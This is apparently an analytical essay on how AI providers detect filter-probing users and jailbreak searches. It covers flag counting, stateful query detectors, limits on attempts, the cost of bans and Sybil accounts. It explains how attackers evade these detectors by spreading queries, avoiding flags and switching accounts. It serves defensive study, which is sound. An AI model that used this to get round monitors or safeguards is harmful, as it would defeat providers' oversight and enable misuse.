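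A verified purpose is much stronger evidence than a stated one. If probers say "I have a contract for this test" as often as real testers do, the statement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds. Verification is more informative because probers will usually fail it. Suppose 20% of real professionals and 1% of probers have passed a provider's vetting programme. A professional is then 20 times as likely as a prober to be vetted, so vetting lowers the odds that an account is probing from 1:10 to 1:200.

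Under the same assumptions, a lack of verification is only weak evidence of adversarial intent. It applies to 80% of the professionals and 99% of the probers, a ratio of about 1.2. A provider that treats unverified users as suspects would mostly suspect people who never applied for verification. The evidence would be stronger if nearly every professional had enrolled, but freelance testers and students may have no institution to vouch for them.

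### Why five flags from one task are not five pieces of evidence

The 93% also depends on the flags being independent, and flags from one task are not. A filter that flags a request will probably flag a follow-up question on the same subject. Suppose all five flags came from one afternoon's work on one task, and that after the first flag, the filter flags later requests in the task equally often whether or not the user is a prober. Then only the first flag carries any information, with a ratio of 15, and the other four have a ratio of 1 each. With the five clean requests, the combined ratio is 2.8 instead of 141,000, and the chance that the account is probing is about 1 in 3,600.

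Better filters can make this problem worse. If a filter reads the whole conversation, as the one in *Constitutional Classifiers++* does, one alarming passage early on can affect how it classifies everything that follows. In the Microsoft support forum thread *Azure OpenAI API*, a developer complained of false jailbreak alerts. A reply said that wording earlier in the context, including text that the developer's own software had inserted, might cause the filter to flag the entire sequence. A forum reply is weak evidence about Microsoft's filter, but the mechanism is plausible for any filter that uses context.

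Wald's test is vulnerable to this kind of dependence. Jung and colleagues noted that when failures tend to follow failures, the score usually reaches a threshold sooner. The observer then reaches a verdict on less evidence than the score indicates. The correct remedy is to estimate how often an ordinary user would produce the whole run of flags, instead of multiplying the separate probabilities, but this requires far more data.

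Their program used a cruder remedy, counting only the first connection to each address. An AI provider could similarly group requests by task and count each group once. The toxicology student with twelve flags on twelve topics would still look suspicious, so grouping does not solve the problem for professionals. It also discards information if applied too strictly, because twelve versions of one request may be the best evidence of probing. A provider would do better to count the group as one flag and separately examine how its versions differ.

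### A rule that counts and a monitor that reads

Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails Detected Multiple Violations by a Single User* (2024) is close to the simplest counting rule a company could use. Elastic sells software for searching logs, and Bedrock is Amazon's service for running AI models, with filters called guardrails that each customer configures. Every ten minutes, the rule searches the past hour of logs, counts the violations for each combination of user, model and cloud account, and raises a medium-severity alert if any count is greater than one.

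Two flags within an hour trigger the rule, however many requests the user sent. In the hypothetical example, an ordinary user who sends thirty requests in an hour has a 12% chance of triggering it, while a prober is almost certain to. The alert therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 8 and raises the chance of probing from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,200. A program that automatically retries a blocked request once could trigger the rule without any human action.

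Elastic doesn't present the alert as proof, and lists user misunderstandings and overly strict policies as causes of false positives. In its investigation guide, it tells analysts to read the account's prompts and responses from the last 24 hours, look for other alerts from the last 48 hours, and check whether the person was testing a new model or policy. These steps add context that the count lacks. They are practical for a company that can ask its own employee, but would be much harder for a provider with 100 million accounts.

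Elastic has a related rule, *AWS Bedrock Guardrails Detected Multiple Policy Violations Within a Single Blocked Request*, which treats several violations in one request as a sign that malice is more likely. The violations all come from the same text, so they are far from independent. For example, a question about poisoning in a crime novel could match one category for violence and another for dangerous substances. Elastic gives this rule a lower severity, which seems right.

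Microsoft describes a more elaborate system for its Azure OpenAI service. It scores how often and how severely a customer's traffic sets off the filters, as well as the "intentionality of the behavior", such as recurring jailbreak attempts. By default, language models review a sample of the suspicious traffic, and employees may look at cases the automated review can't settle. Repeated jailbreak attempts are better evidence of intent than repeated flags on sensitive topics. But a company that attacks its own chatbot to find weaknesses before release will also produce many of them, so someone still needs to know about the customer.

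At the other extreme from Elastic's rule is a monitor that reads many conversations together. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built one to find misuse that someone has divided among several accounts. It works in four steps:

1. An ordinary filter gives each new request a suspicion score.
2. The system converts the conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and places it in a cluster with similar conversations from any account.
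3. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious conversations, without duplicates.
4. If the new request is suspicious in itself, or the cluster has collected enough moderately suspicious conversations, a language model reads them together and decides whether to block.

The fourth step differs most from counting because, after several weak signals, a language model reads the text of the requests and can detect whether they fit together or are unrelated. This step runs rarely, so about 99% of traffic saw almost no delay. In simulated traffic, the monitor caught divided attacks about 30% earlier than a standard monitor did. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same attempt on different accounts.

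The advantage shrank as the researchers added more harmless traffic, and even their larger simulation had only 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Real probing is presumably much rarer. The researchers also labeled all exercises in exploiting software as forbidden, and ordinary programming and defensive security work as allowed. This was a reasonable way to get clear labels, and they said they were not recommending it as a policy. But the monitor therefore learned to distinguish hacking from other work, and a penetration tester with a contract would have counted as an attacker. Similar conversations can also come from unconnected people, and *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) points out that the visible traffic may be identical whether or not the people behind it are connected.

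### Detectors that judge a user's history

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025), the retitled covert-adversaries benchmark, tested a detector that judges each user separately, one of the first for language models. To get harmful questions that were hard enough to matter, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues kept only those that well-protected models refused, weak models got wrong, and strong models without safeguards answered consistently. About 1% of 4,800 candidates survived, leaving 50 in biology plus some in cybersecurity.

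The defence gives every prompt a harmfulness score and keeps each user's 30 highest-scoring prompts in a buffer, however old they are. A language model then reads the buffer and labels the user harmful or benign. Keeping the highest-scoring prompts instead of the latest ones matters for users with long histories, whose few relevant requests may be hundreds of messages apart. The simulated users in the test had sent between 10 and 400 prompts.

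The researchers measured success by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Model reading the prompts | AUC without the buffer | AUC with the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters), trained on these attacks | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | 0.71 | 0.86 |

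The larger model was worse at first but benefited much more from the history, which suggests that finding a pattern across prompts takes more general ability than scoring one prompt. The test was fairer than most because the harmless users' prompts came from an existing set of questions about hazardous knowledge that leading models almost never refuse. These prompts were closer to borderline use than everyday requests would have been. The main limitation was that an attacker who adapted to the defence could still considerably increase its false alarms. Even without such an attacker, an AUC of 0.86 would be modest, since it averages over all thresholds and a provider can use only those with very few false alarms.

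Newer detectors also do better when they see more history. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tested a detector with and without the user's earlier messages, flagging a conversation if any message set off the detector. When the detector saw each message alone, it wrongly flagged 51% of harmless conversations and missed 6.3% of harmful ones. When it also saw the earlier messages, those rates fell to 22% and 4.2%. The likelihood ratio of an alarm rose from 1.8 to 4.4, which is still so weak that an alarm can only be a reason to look further.

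More history is not always better. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) cites research in which monitors of AI agents often did better when they saw less. Its own benchmark includes a monitor that extracts the relevant quotes and then scores only those. The buffer of 30 prompts relies on the same idea.

*A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns* (2026) borrows from banks, which judge a payment partly by the customer's recent transactions. It tests the approach on about 6,000 synthetic cases. Many of these are earlier and later stages of the same interaction, so the cases are not all independent and represent fewer than 6,000 separate histories.

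The *Magnet* detector tracks which parts of an attack a user has obtained across sessions. Experts first list the components each attack requires. A language model then reads the answers from each session and marks the components they contain. Marks carry over between sessions, and each component counts only once, so five requests for the same login page count as one. The system raises an alarm when the user has collected a set fraction of the components for any listed attack, and a reviewer can see which components those are.

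The researchers compared *Magnet* with a detector that judged each session alone and one that picked out the 20 most suspicious messages from the whole history. They ranked the three by F1, a score that combines recall, the share of attackers caught, with precision, the share of alarms that are right. *Magnet* came first with 84.0%, ahead of 81.8% for the selected messages and 61.0% for single sessions. But as Pramod and colleagues point out, misuse is common in benchmarks and rare in reality, and F1 depends on how common it is. The *Magnet* test set was balanced between attacks and other use. If that means half and half, the published figures imply the following:

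| Detector | Attackers caught | Alarms that were right in the test | Likelihood ratio of an alarm | Alarms that would be right if 1 user in 10,000 were an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 44.6% | 96.2% | 25 | 0.25% |
| 20 most suspicious messages | 72.0% | 94.5% | 17 | 0.17% |
| *Magnet* | 75.0% | about 95% | 21 | 0.21% |

The last column is only a rough guide, since the test had 336 scenarios and a few more or fewer false alarms would change it noticeably. Even so, it shows that *Magnet*'s lead over the selected messages amounts to about five extra attackers caught, and that none of the three detectors could justify a ban on its own. To raise the probability from 0.21% to 90%, the provider would need further evidence with a likelihood ratio of more than 4,000.

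*Magnet* can find only attacks that an expert has listed in advance. Like counting flags, it also has trouble telling legitimate security testers from attackers. Companies hire security firms to send their employees fake phishing emails and see who clicks. A consultant preparing such a test will collect a login page, an email and a link, just as a criminal would. She differs from the criminal in having the client's permission, which *Magnet* cannot detect from the model's answers.

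## How limits on attempts raise the cost of an attack

A provider can make an attack harder by limiting attempts, without first deciding which users are attackers. A consultant writing a fake phishing email and a criminal writing a real one may leave the same record, but neither needs thousands of attempts unless they are searching for a way past the filter. A limit therefore has little effect on most users but greatly hinders anyone conducting such a search. It reduces the attacker's query budget, which is the number of attempts they can make before the provider steps in or they run out of money or time.

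### What a limit can count

Providers can limit all requests, flagged requests or similar requests. The rules in this table are hypothetical.

| What the provider limits | Example of a rule | Effect on an attacker | Who else runs into it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 1,000 a day per account | Slows the search | Coding agents, busy companies |
| Flagged requests | Ten flags end the account | Every failure uses up part of an account | Penetration testers, toxicology students |
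| Similar requests | No more than 20 near-copies of one request | Blocks a search that proceeds by small changes | Developers debugging a prompt, apps that fill in a template |

A limit on all requests is the weakest of these limits, because providers sell requests and can't set it very low. If each account can make 1,000 requests a day, an attacker who needs 100,000 attempts could finish in 100 days with one account, or in one day with 100 accounts. Closing an account after 10 flagged requests is much stricter. If the filter flags 30% of the attempts, an account lasts for about 33 attempts, and the same attack uses up about 3,000 accounts.

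Once flags lead to bans, an attacker is limited more by the number of flagged attempts than by the total number of requests. Suppose a request costs a twentieth of a cent, a new account costs $5, and an account is banned after ten flags. Each flag then costs the attacker 50 cents, a thousand times the price of the request itself. The attacker therefore has a reason to make extra requests if they help avoid flags.

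Attackers who avoid flags by sending only requests that will almost certainly pass learn very little from each one, and those who never get a flag don't know where the boundary is. A block-or-pass result can provide up to one bit of information, but only about 0.3 bits if the chance of a flag is 5%. Cautious attackers therefore need more requests, so the limit on all requests starts to constrain them too.

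### Nearby queries from one account

The idea of limiting similar requests comes from research on image classifiers, programs that label what a picture shows. An adversarial example is a picture that has been changed so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but that the classifier labels incorrectly. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the classifier's responses and has to find those changes by submitting many slightly different versions of one picture.

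Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, used this repetition to catch the attacker. Their method is an early case of stateful detection, which keeps a history of requests and judges them together. For each new picture x, the system finds the 50 most similar pictures that the same account has sent before, and calculates the average distance to them:

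d(x) = ( ‖E(x) − E(x₁)‖ + … + ‖E(x) − E(x₅₀)‖ ) ÷ 50

E is a neural network that turns a picture into 256 numbers, trained so that pictures that look alike get similar numbers. The system uses these numbers to measure the average distance between a new picture and its nearest neighbours among the account's earlier pictures. If that average falls below a threshold, the system treats the picture as part of an attack, cancels the account and clears its history. Comparing with more neighbours allowed a stricter threshold at the same rate of false alarms, but the benefit levelled off at around 50 neighbours. The detector also can't react until an account has sent that many pictures.

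Chen and colleagues tested the method on small colour images. Two standard attacks always succeeded eventually, but the faster one needed about 14,700 queries and triggered 288 detections, and the slower one needed about 325,000 queries and triggered 6,377. Both were detected once every 51 queries, which is about as early as the design allows. The best attack they adapted to the defence succeeded 76% of the time and still triggered 97 detections, so it would have used up 97 accounts to mislabel one picture.

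Chen and colleagues also calculated the cost of avoiding detection altogether. Without the defence, the best attack cost about $20 at Google's price at the time, $1.50 per 1,000 queries. Completing it from one account without being detected would have cost about $1,500 if the system stored the last 10,000 queries. If it stored the last 100 hours of queries, the attack would have taken over a year. Going through 97 accounts is cheaper than paying the $1,500 if each account costs less than about $15, so the protection depends on the price of a new account. They assumed that opening one would involve some practical burden, such as supplying a valid credit card or phone number.

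Ordinary customers could lose their accounts even at a low rate of false alarms. Chen and colleagues set the detector's threshold to flag 0.1% of an ordinary collection of pictures, and said that a real service might need a lower rate. Google allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute, so a customer who used the full allowance would have set off nearly two false alarms a minute. Under this scheme, any one of them could end the account.

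### Similar queries from any account

An attacker with spare accounts can carry on after each ban. In an example from Li, Shan and colleagues, in *Blacklight* (2022), an attacker who did so got answers to 322 of 328 queries despite Chen and colleagues' detector. Blacklight therefore ignores accounts and compares each new picture with recent pictures from everyone:

1. It adds a secret random pattern to the picture and rounds the result coarsely, so that most tiny changes disappear.
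2. It cuts the resulting row of numbers into overlapping segments and converts each segment into a hash, a short code that nobody can practically turn back into the original.
3. It keeps 50 of these hashes as the picture's fingerprint.
4. It looks for stored fingerprints that share hashes with the new one.

If F(x) is the fingerprint of the new picture and F(y) a stored one, the system rejects the new picture when

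the largest value of |F(x) ∩ F(y)|, over all stored y, is greater than 25.

If more than half of the hashes match, the system rejects the query but leaves the account alone. Li and colleagues reasoned that a ban harshly penalizes a user flagged by mistake and does little to stop an attacker who has other accounts. When the system rejects a query instead, an innocent user loses one answer, and an attacker learns nothing about the classifier from that query.

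The Blacklight paper tested eight attacks on four image-labelling tasks. Blacklight usually detected an attack within two to eight queries, but it needed up to 42 on average for one slow attack. No attack succeeded within 100,000 queries, even though several nearly always succeeded without the defence. Blacklight was also fast enough for a large service. With a million stored queries, it took 4 to 8 milliseconds to check a small picture, while Chen and colleagues' method took about 12 seconds when it had to search every user's history.

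Blacklight's false alarm rate depended on what people sent. It wrongly flagged 0.37% of a million varied pictures, but 1.74% of the frames in a collection of face videos, where neighbouring frames look alike. Li and colleagues removed exact copies before the video test, which left out another source of false alarms. An exact copy shares all 50 hashes with the original, so Blacklight would reject it. Anyone who uploaded the same photo twice before the system cleared its memory, which it does every day or two, would be flagged as an attacker.

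### The trade-off between detection and false alarms

A looser definition of "similar" flags more attack queries but also more innocent ones. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) tried to determine the best possible trade-off between the two in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*.

They began with a simplified detector that rounds every number in a picture to the nearest whole number and flags a picture that rounds to the same result as an earlier one. The attacker takes an ordinary picture and adds random noise with a standard deviation of β to each of its d numbers. The detection rate then has a ceiling:

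detection rate ≤ 1 − [2 − 2Φ(1/(2β))]ᵈ × (1 − false-alarm rate)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the chance that a normally distributed number falls below a given value. The square bracket is the chance that the noise moves one number by more than half a unit, usually enough to change how it rounds. For a "picture" made of a single number, the formula gives these ceilings:

| Spread of the attacker's queries (β) | Ceiling with 0.1% false alarms | Ceiling with 10% false alarms |
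|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 95% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 71% |
| 1 | 38% | 44% |

Accepting a hundred times as many false alarms raises the ceiling by only a few points, while a wider spread lowers it a lot. But real pictures contain thousands of numbers, which makes d so large that the ceiling is close to 100% and hardly constrains anything.

Hooda and colleagues also proved a version for other measures of similarity. It amounts to

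detection rate ≤ chance that ‖δ‖ ≤ (K_U/K_L) × M ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate)

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the attacker's change, M is the average distance between two ordinary pictures, and K_U/K_L measures how unevenly the detector stretches distances. This ratio is never below 1, so the ceiling stays near 100% until the attacker's changes are about as large as the difference between two unrelated pictures. The theorem doesn't rule out a detector that is nearly perfect against small changes.

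Their experiments are better evidence of a trade-off. On collections of up to a million pictures, Blacklight and a similar defence could catch more attack queries only by raising more false alarms, and this trade-off got worse as the attack queries spread out.

Spreading queries out also hurts the attacker, because widely spaced queries locate the boundary less precisely. Li and colleagues saw this when they gave attackers some of Blacklight's settings. The attackers got queries past the detector but learned too little from them for any attack to succeed. A detector that people can evade may therefore still make an attack harder, if evading it makes each query less useful. How much less useful depends on the attacker's skill. Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, adapted attacks to four such defences, including Blacklight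 and Chen and colleagues' detector, and raised the success rate to almost 100%.

### Does similarity carry over to language?

Results are mixed for inputs other than images. *MalProtect* (2023) tested defences for malware detectors and found that attacks evaded earlier stateful defences at least 60% of the time in most cases, but evaded a defence designed for malware at most about 18% of the time. Defences that work on images evidently need more adaptation than a change of input to work on malware.

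Li and colleagues also tested Blacklight on text. They converted the words of film reviews into numbers, took fingerprints as before, and ran three attacks meant to make a classifier misread a review. Blacklight flagged at least 99.7% of the attack queries and wrongly flagged 0.49% of ordinary ones. These results are encouraging, but the attacks suited the defence because each made small edits to one review and had to keep it recognisable.

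Someone looking for a jailbreak does not have to send similar requests. Two requests for the same forbidden instructions may not share a sentence, and a person who gives up on one approach can start again with completely different wording. Ordinary requests often overlap heavily. Many apps wrap every customer's question in the same long template. Chat software commonly re-sends the whole conversation with each new message, so a simple fingerprint rule might reject the second message of a normal chat. Comparing only the newest message would help, but Jin and colleagues found that users also repeat their own requests.

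A provider can catch paraphrases by comparing the meanings of requests instead of their wording, as the monitor that clusters similar conversations does. But this also groups together all the students who have the same pharmacology assignment. Similar meaning is therefore a better reason to read the requests together than to reject the latest one.

Comparing the wording of queries probably works best against automated searches that change a text a little at a time. These searches produce the long runs of near-copies that the image defences were built to catch, and few people would type such a run by hand. A developer's automated tests might produce one, so the provider would still have to check whether a run was an attack. Keeping a separate history for each account creates another difficulty. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) points out that such defences assume that the defender can tell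 which queries come from the same person, and that different people rarely work together.

### What 660,000 attempts would cost

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*. The paper reported an automated attack that found universal jailbreaks for an Anthropic filter after about 660,000 queries costing $330, and for an OpenAI filter after about 800,000 queries costing $210. The accounts used were exempt from bans. The Institute recommended monitoring traffic in batches instead of judging each interaction alone.

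The cost could be very different on accounts that a provider can ban. A rough formula is

cost = queries × price per query + (queries × share flagged ÷ flags per account) × price per account

Suppose the filter flags 30% of the 660,000 queries, the provider closes an account after ten flags, and a new account costs $5. These three figures are invented. The attack would draw 198,000 flags and use up 19,800 accounts. Those accounts would cost $99,000, 300 times as much as the queries.

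Changing the assumptions changes the answer enormously:

| Change to the example | Accounts used | Cost of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19,800 | $99,000 |
| Three flags end an account | 66,000 | $330,000 |
| The filter flags 5% of queries | 3,300 | $16,500 |
| An account costs 50 cents | 19,800 | $9,900 |
| The attack needs a tenth of the queries | 1,980 | $9,900 |
| The last three changes together | 330 | $165 |

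In the bottom row, the bans cost the attacker only $165, compared with $99,000 in the original example. The provider directly sets only one of these figures, the number of flags per account. It can influence the price of an account by asking for more proof of identity, but that price also depends on the market for extra accounts.

The sum also assumes that the provider counts every flag, acts at once on the tenth, and never notices that the accounts belong together. It assumes that the attacker can always buy another account at the same price and loses no progress when switching. If the provider can link even some of the accounts, it can close them before they reach ten flags, which raises the cost of the attack.

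The least plausible assumption is that an attacker who risks being banned would behave the same way as the Institute's testers, who had no reason to avoid flags because their accounts were exempt from bans. A criminal paying 50 cents for each flag would look for a method that triggers fewer of them, and might find one or find that the attack no longer works.

The sum also excludes labour. The UK AI Security Institute said that a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with the institute's help. The researcher's salary for that time would far exceed $330. Bans add repetitive work, since each account in the example lasts for only 33 queries. If opening an account takes a minute, opening 19,800 takes 330 hours, unless the attacker automates that step too.

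### How many flags to allow

A provider could make the attack harder by ending accounts after three flags, but it would also ban more innocent people. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off in *Gandalf the Red*, using an online game from the security company Lakera in which players try to trick a language model into revealing a password. They collected about 280,000 prompts from about 15,000 players in the autumn of 2024.

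The researchers looked at games in which the winning prompt had passed three defences: a search for telltale words, a second check by a language model, and stricter instructions to the model itself. They then ran each player's earlier, failed prompts through the same defences and counted the flags. Ending a session after three flags from the combined defences would have stopped 75% of these attacks.

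The 75% figure may be too high for a real attacker. The players didn't face the three-flag rule when they wrote their prompts, so they had no reason to be careful. The rule also ended only the session, so a player who could open another for free would lose very little.

Everyone who plays the game is an attacker, so Pfister and colleagues needed other data to estimate how the defences affect ordinary users. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chats and wrote 60 harmless but borderline prompts that they expected to trigger the defences, such as a pupil's question about a cipher or a request for advice on protecting a password. With GPT-4 as the model, the combined defences wrongly flagged 1.9% of the ordinary prompts and 26.3% of the borderline ones.

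They then calculated how many user sessions would survive a given limit. If each of L requests has the same chance p of a false flag, and T flags end the session, then

chance of finishing = Σ C(L, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ᴸ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to T − 1

C(L, k) is the number of ways to choose k requests out of L. They averaged this over the session lengths seen in the game. Putting the two GPT-4 rates into the formula for fixed lengths shows how quickly a limit of three flags becomes a problem:

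| Requests in the session | Ordinary sessions ended by mistake | Borderline sessions ended by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07% | 51% |
| 20 | 0.6% | 93% |
| 50 | 7% | over 99.9% |

The borderline column shows a bad case because Pfister and colleagues wrote those prompts to be difficult. There are also so few of them that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 40%. The formula treats flags as independent, although flags from the same task tend to occur together. Still, a penetration tester would be closer to the borderline column than to the ordinary one.

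Even at the 1.9% false-flag rate in the ordinary column, a user collects a third flag after about 158 requests on average. Many people send that many in a few weeks, so a lifetime limit would not work. The provider would have to let old flags expire or count flags as a share of all requests, and both rules allow a patient attacker more attempts.

Pfister and colleagues suggest choosing the limit that gives the highest value of

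V = (1 − λ) × share of attackers stopped + λ × share of user sessions completed

where λ is the weight the provider gives to its users. With λ at 0.4 and the borderline prompts as the test of usability, the best limit for the combined defences was two flags. This formula treats one per cent of attackers and one per cent of users as comparable quantities. If only one account in 10,000 is probing, the second group is about 10,000 times larger, so a provider would have to build both the base rate and the harm that each attacker could do into λ. A weight that seems balanced, such as 0.4, could otherwise lead to a very harsh rule.

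### From effort and bans to an estimate of risk

Neither the game nor the Institute's test measured how bans would affect a determined attacker. Tests on exempt accounts show how many queries an attack needs when flags have no consequences, but not how many accounts the attacker would use up, how hard those accounts would be to replace, or whether the attacker would give up before succeeding.

However, repeatedly banning testers leaves them less time to look for weaknesses in the filter and makes their results more erratic, which is a good reason to exempt them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to avoid this problem. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level, and the one in this paper is for a hypothetical provider that wants to stop novices from causing large-scale harm.

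The provider in their example runs two tests. In the main one, hired attackers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests. The provider doesn't ban them, but whenever it would have, it tells them and adds a penalty to their recorded time. A second team estimates the right penalty by trying to get new accounts past the provider's identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't use. The main testers can so keep working, but unlike the Institute's testers, they have a reason to avoid bans.

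The result is a curve that relates the number of harmful requests answered to the time spent getting past the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues use it to stretch the attacker's timetable. Let Q be the number of useful requests a novice makes per week with an unprotected model, and E(r) the extra time that the filter and the bans add to the first r requests. Then

p_protected( r/Q + E(r) ) = p_unprotected( r/Q )

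where p is the chance of success after a given amount of time. The attacker gets equally far, but later. The annual risk is

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, and f(t) describes how long people keep trying. Safeguards reduce the risk because some people give up before they reach the point where they might succeed.

An invented example shows how much work bans can add. Suppose there are 50 attempts a year, and anyone who finishes the necessary work has a 10% chance of success. With an unprotected model, the work takes ten weeks. Getting past the filter adds ten weeks, and 20 bans at half a week each add another ten.

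| Situation | Time needed | Attempts that last that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 60 weeks | 1% | 0.05 |
| Unprotected model | 10 weeks | 40% | 2 |
| Filter without bans | 20 weeks | 15% | 0.75 |
| Filter and bans | 30 weeks | 5% | 0.25 |

The risk the model adds is the difference from the first row. Bans reduce it from 0.70 to 0.20 successes a year. But if 12% of attempts, rather than 5%, lasted 30 weeks, the figure with bans would be 0.55. Nobody can observe this share directly, so the method relies on expert judgement for one of its most important numbers. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They say that some of its assumptions are false, but that a provider can choose them to err on the side of caution.

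This safety case considers money only indirectly, by defining a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. A novice couldn't afford the 19,800 accounts in the earlier example at $5 each, but could at $1 each. A criminal group or a government could pay either price, but this safety case doesn't cover them.

Another assumption is that attempts are independent. In practice, one person's search can spare others the effort, such as when someone publishes a jailbreak or attackers pool their budgets. The hypothetical provider therefore continues testing after launch and lets its testers use any jailbreaks circulating online. It buys jailbreaks on the black market if their price falls to what a novice might pay. It also updates its filters every 24 hours to block the jailbreaks it has found, so an attacker who has finished a long search may soon have to start another.

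Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly made the safeguards useless. In their example, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable level because the novices in the model needed weeks or months of help, and the provider had promised to respond within one month. The argument is much harder to make for harms that take only a few requests, because an attacker with a working jailbreak could finish before collecting enough flags to lose a single account.

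## One operator behind many accounts

Limits on attempts apply to each account separately, so an attacker who loses one account can continue with another. Security researchers use the terms Sybil accounts and sockpuppets for accounts that one operator runs while posing as many people. Each account's record can look unremarkable. If a provider closes accounts at ten flags, an operator with 50 accounts can collect nine flags on each, 450 in all, without losing any.

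### Douceur's argument

Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, explained why this is so hard to prevent. The paper concerns peer-to-peer networks, in which computers store files for one another and nobody is in charge. These networks keep copies of a file on several computers for safety, which doesn't help if one owner controls all of those computers under different names. The argument has seven steps:

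1. A participant sees the others only as identities that send messages, and can't look behind an identity to find out who controls it.
2. To find out whether two identities belong to different parties, a participant can ask a trusted authority, run its own tests, or rely on other participants to vouch for them.
3. Suppose there is no trusted authority.
4. A test can show that two identities belong to different parties only if it sets a task that one party could not do alone. A party with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can do the work of ρ participants, and so can pass as ρ of them.
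5. Unless the tests all happen at the same moment, even a weak party can pass as any number of participants, because it can finish one test and reuse the same resources for the next.
6. Vouching doesn't solve the problem. If q accepted identities are enough to vouch for a newcomer, a party that has obtained q identities can vouch for as many invented ones as it likes.
7. So without a trusted authority, one party can pose as many.

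Vouching can fail even against an attacker with the resources of a single participant. If 10,000 honest participants test newcomers at different times, and ten vouchers are enough to admit a newcomer, that attacker can obtain 1,000 identities. Douceur found that a network could avoid these results only if everyone had nearly equal resources, all tests were simultaneous, and each newcomer needed more vouchers than there were dishonest parties. He considered these conditions unrealistic in any large system.

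An AI provider is better placed than a peer-to-peer network because it decides who gets an account. But issuing an account guarantees only that the account name is unique, and the provider still doesn't know who is behind it. The argument therefore applies until someone who knows the person, such as a bank or a government, vouches for them.

Charging a fee per account is a weak test of whether accounts belong to different people, because an attacker may have far more money than an ordinary customer. If a provider keeps the fee to $5 so that its poorest customers can pay it, an attacker with $5,000 can open a thousand accounts. Verification by text message is no better if the provider doesn't record the phone number, because an attacker can then use the same phone to open many accounts. For company accounts, the provider relies on an administrator to vouch for users, and one administrator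 can add hundreds of colleagues whom the provider has never checked.

*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that a trusted authority can eliminate Sybil accounts only if it gives each person exactly one certificate, and that Douceur offered no method for ensuring this. In practice, someone has to check people manually or in person, which is expensive for a large system.

### What a new account costs

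The strength of a limit on flags therefore depends on the price of a new account. With $5 accounts and a limit of ten flags, as in the earlier example, each flag costs the attacker 50 cents. If the price of an account falls to 50 cents, the provider has to close accounts at the first flag to keep the cost per flag the same, and a toxicology student might lose her account on the first morning. If accounts are free, a limit on flags only takes up the attacker's time.

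A provider can respond by linking an operator's accounts, so that the operator loses them all at once. Suppose an operator buys 20 accounts at $5 each, and the provider allows ten flags per account. If the provider judges the accounts separately, the operator gets 200 flags for $100. If it counts their flags together against a single limit of ten, the cost of a flag rises from 50 cents to $10. The other defence is to check identities, which raises the price of each account directly.

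### Linking accounts by shared traces

Account linking infers from shared traces that several accounts have one operator. Every kind of trace also has innocent explanations:

| Trace | How one operator's accounts come to share it | How strangers come to share it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | One card pays for all of them | A family or an office uses one card |
| Device | The operator signs in to all of them on one computer | Visitors use the same library computer |
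| Network | They connect from one internet address | A university or company sends all its traffic through one address |
| Timing | One account starts when another stops | A lecture ends or a shift begins |
| Content | One account continues another's blocked request | Students have the same assignment |

Clustering software uses these traces to group accounts. It compares pairs of accounts and gives each trace they share a weight, and rarer traces should get higher weights. Two accounts that share a private card are probably connected, while two that share a university's internet address may have nothing else in common. If a pair's total weight passes a threshold, the software links the two accounts, and a set of linked accounts forms a group.

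Chains of links can make these groups far too large. If account A shares a card with account B, and B shares a laptop with account C, the simplest method puts all three in one group even though A and C share nothing. If a consultant has paid with the cards of two client firms, this method could group both firms' staff as one suspected operator. The software can require each new member to share traces with several existing members, but it will then miss operators whose accounts share fewer traces.

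### A false link at a university

The following example uses invented figures. A university sends the traffic of 8,000 AI accounts through one internet address. The provider has banned one of these accounts for probing, and its operator has four more on the same network. The banned account used a chemistry department's card, which also pays for the operator's other four accounts and for those of 39 colleagues. The provider now looks for the operator's remaining accounts:

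| Accounts the provider links to the banned one | Number linked | Operator's | Other people's | Share of links that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same network | 7,999 | 4 | 7,995 | 0.05% |
| Same network and card | 43 | 4 | 39 | 9% |
| Same network and card, and continues the banned account's blocked request | 4 | 3 | 1 | 75% |

Nine in ten of the accounts that share both the network and the card belong to colleagues, so sharing both is not enough to identify the operator's accounts. Only the content of the requests separates most of the colleagues from the operator. Even with that content, the provider misses one of the operator's accounts and wrongly links a colleague who was working on the same problem.

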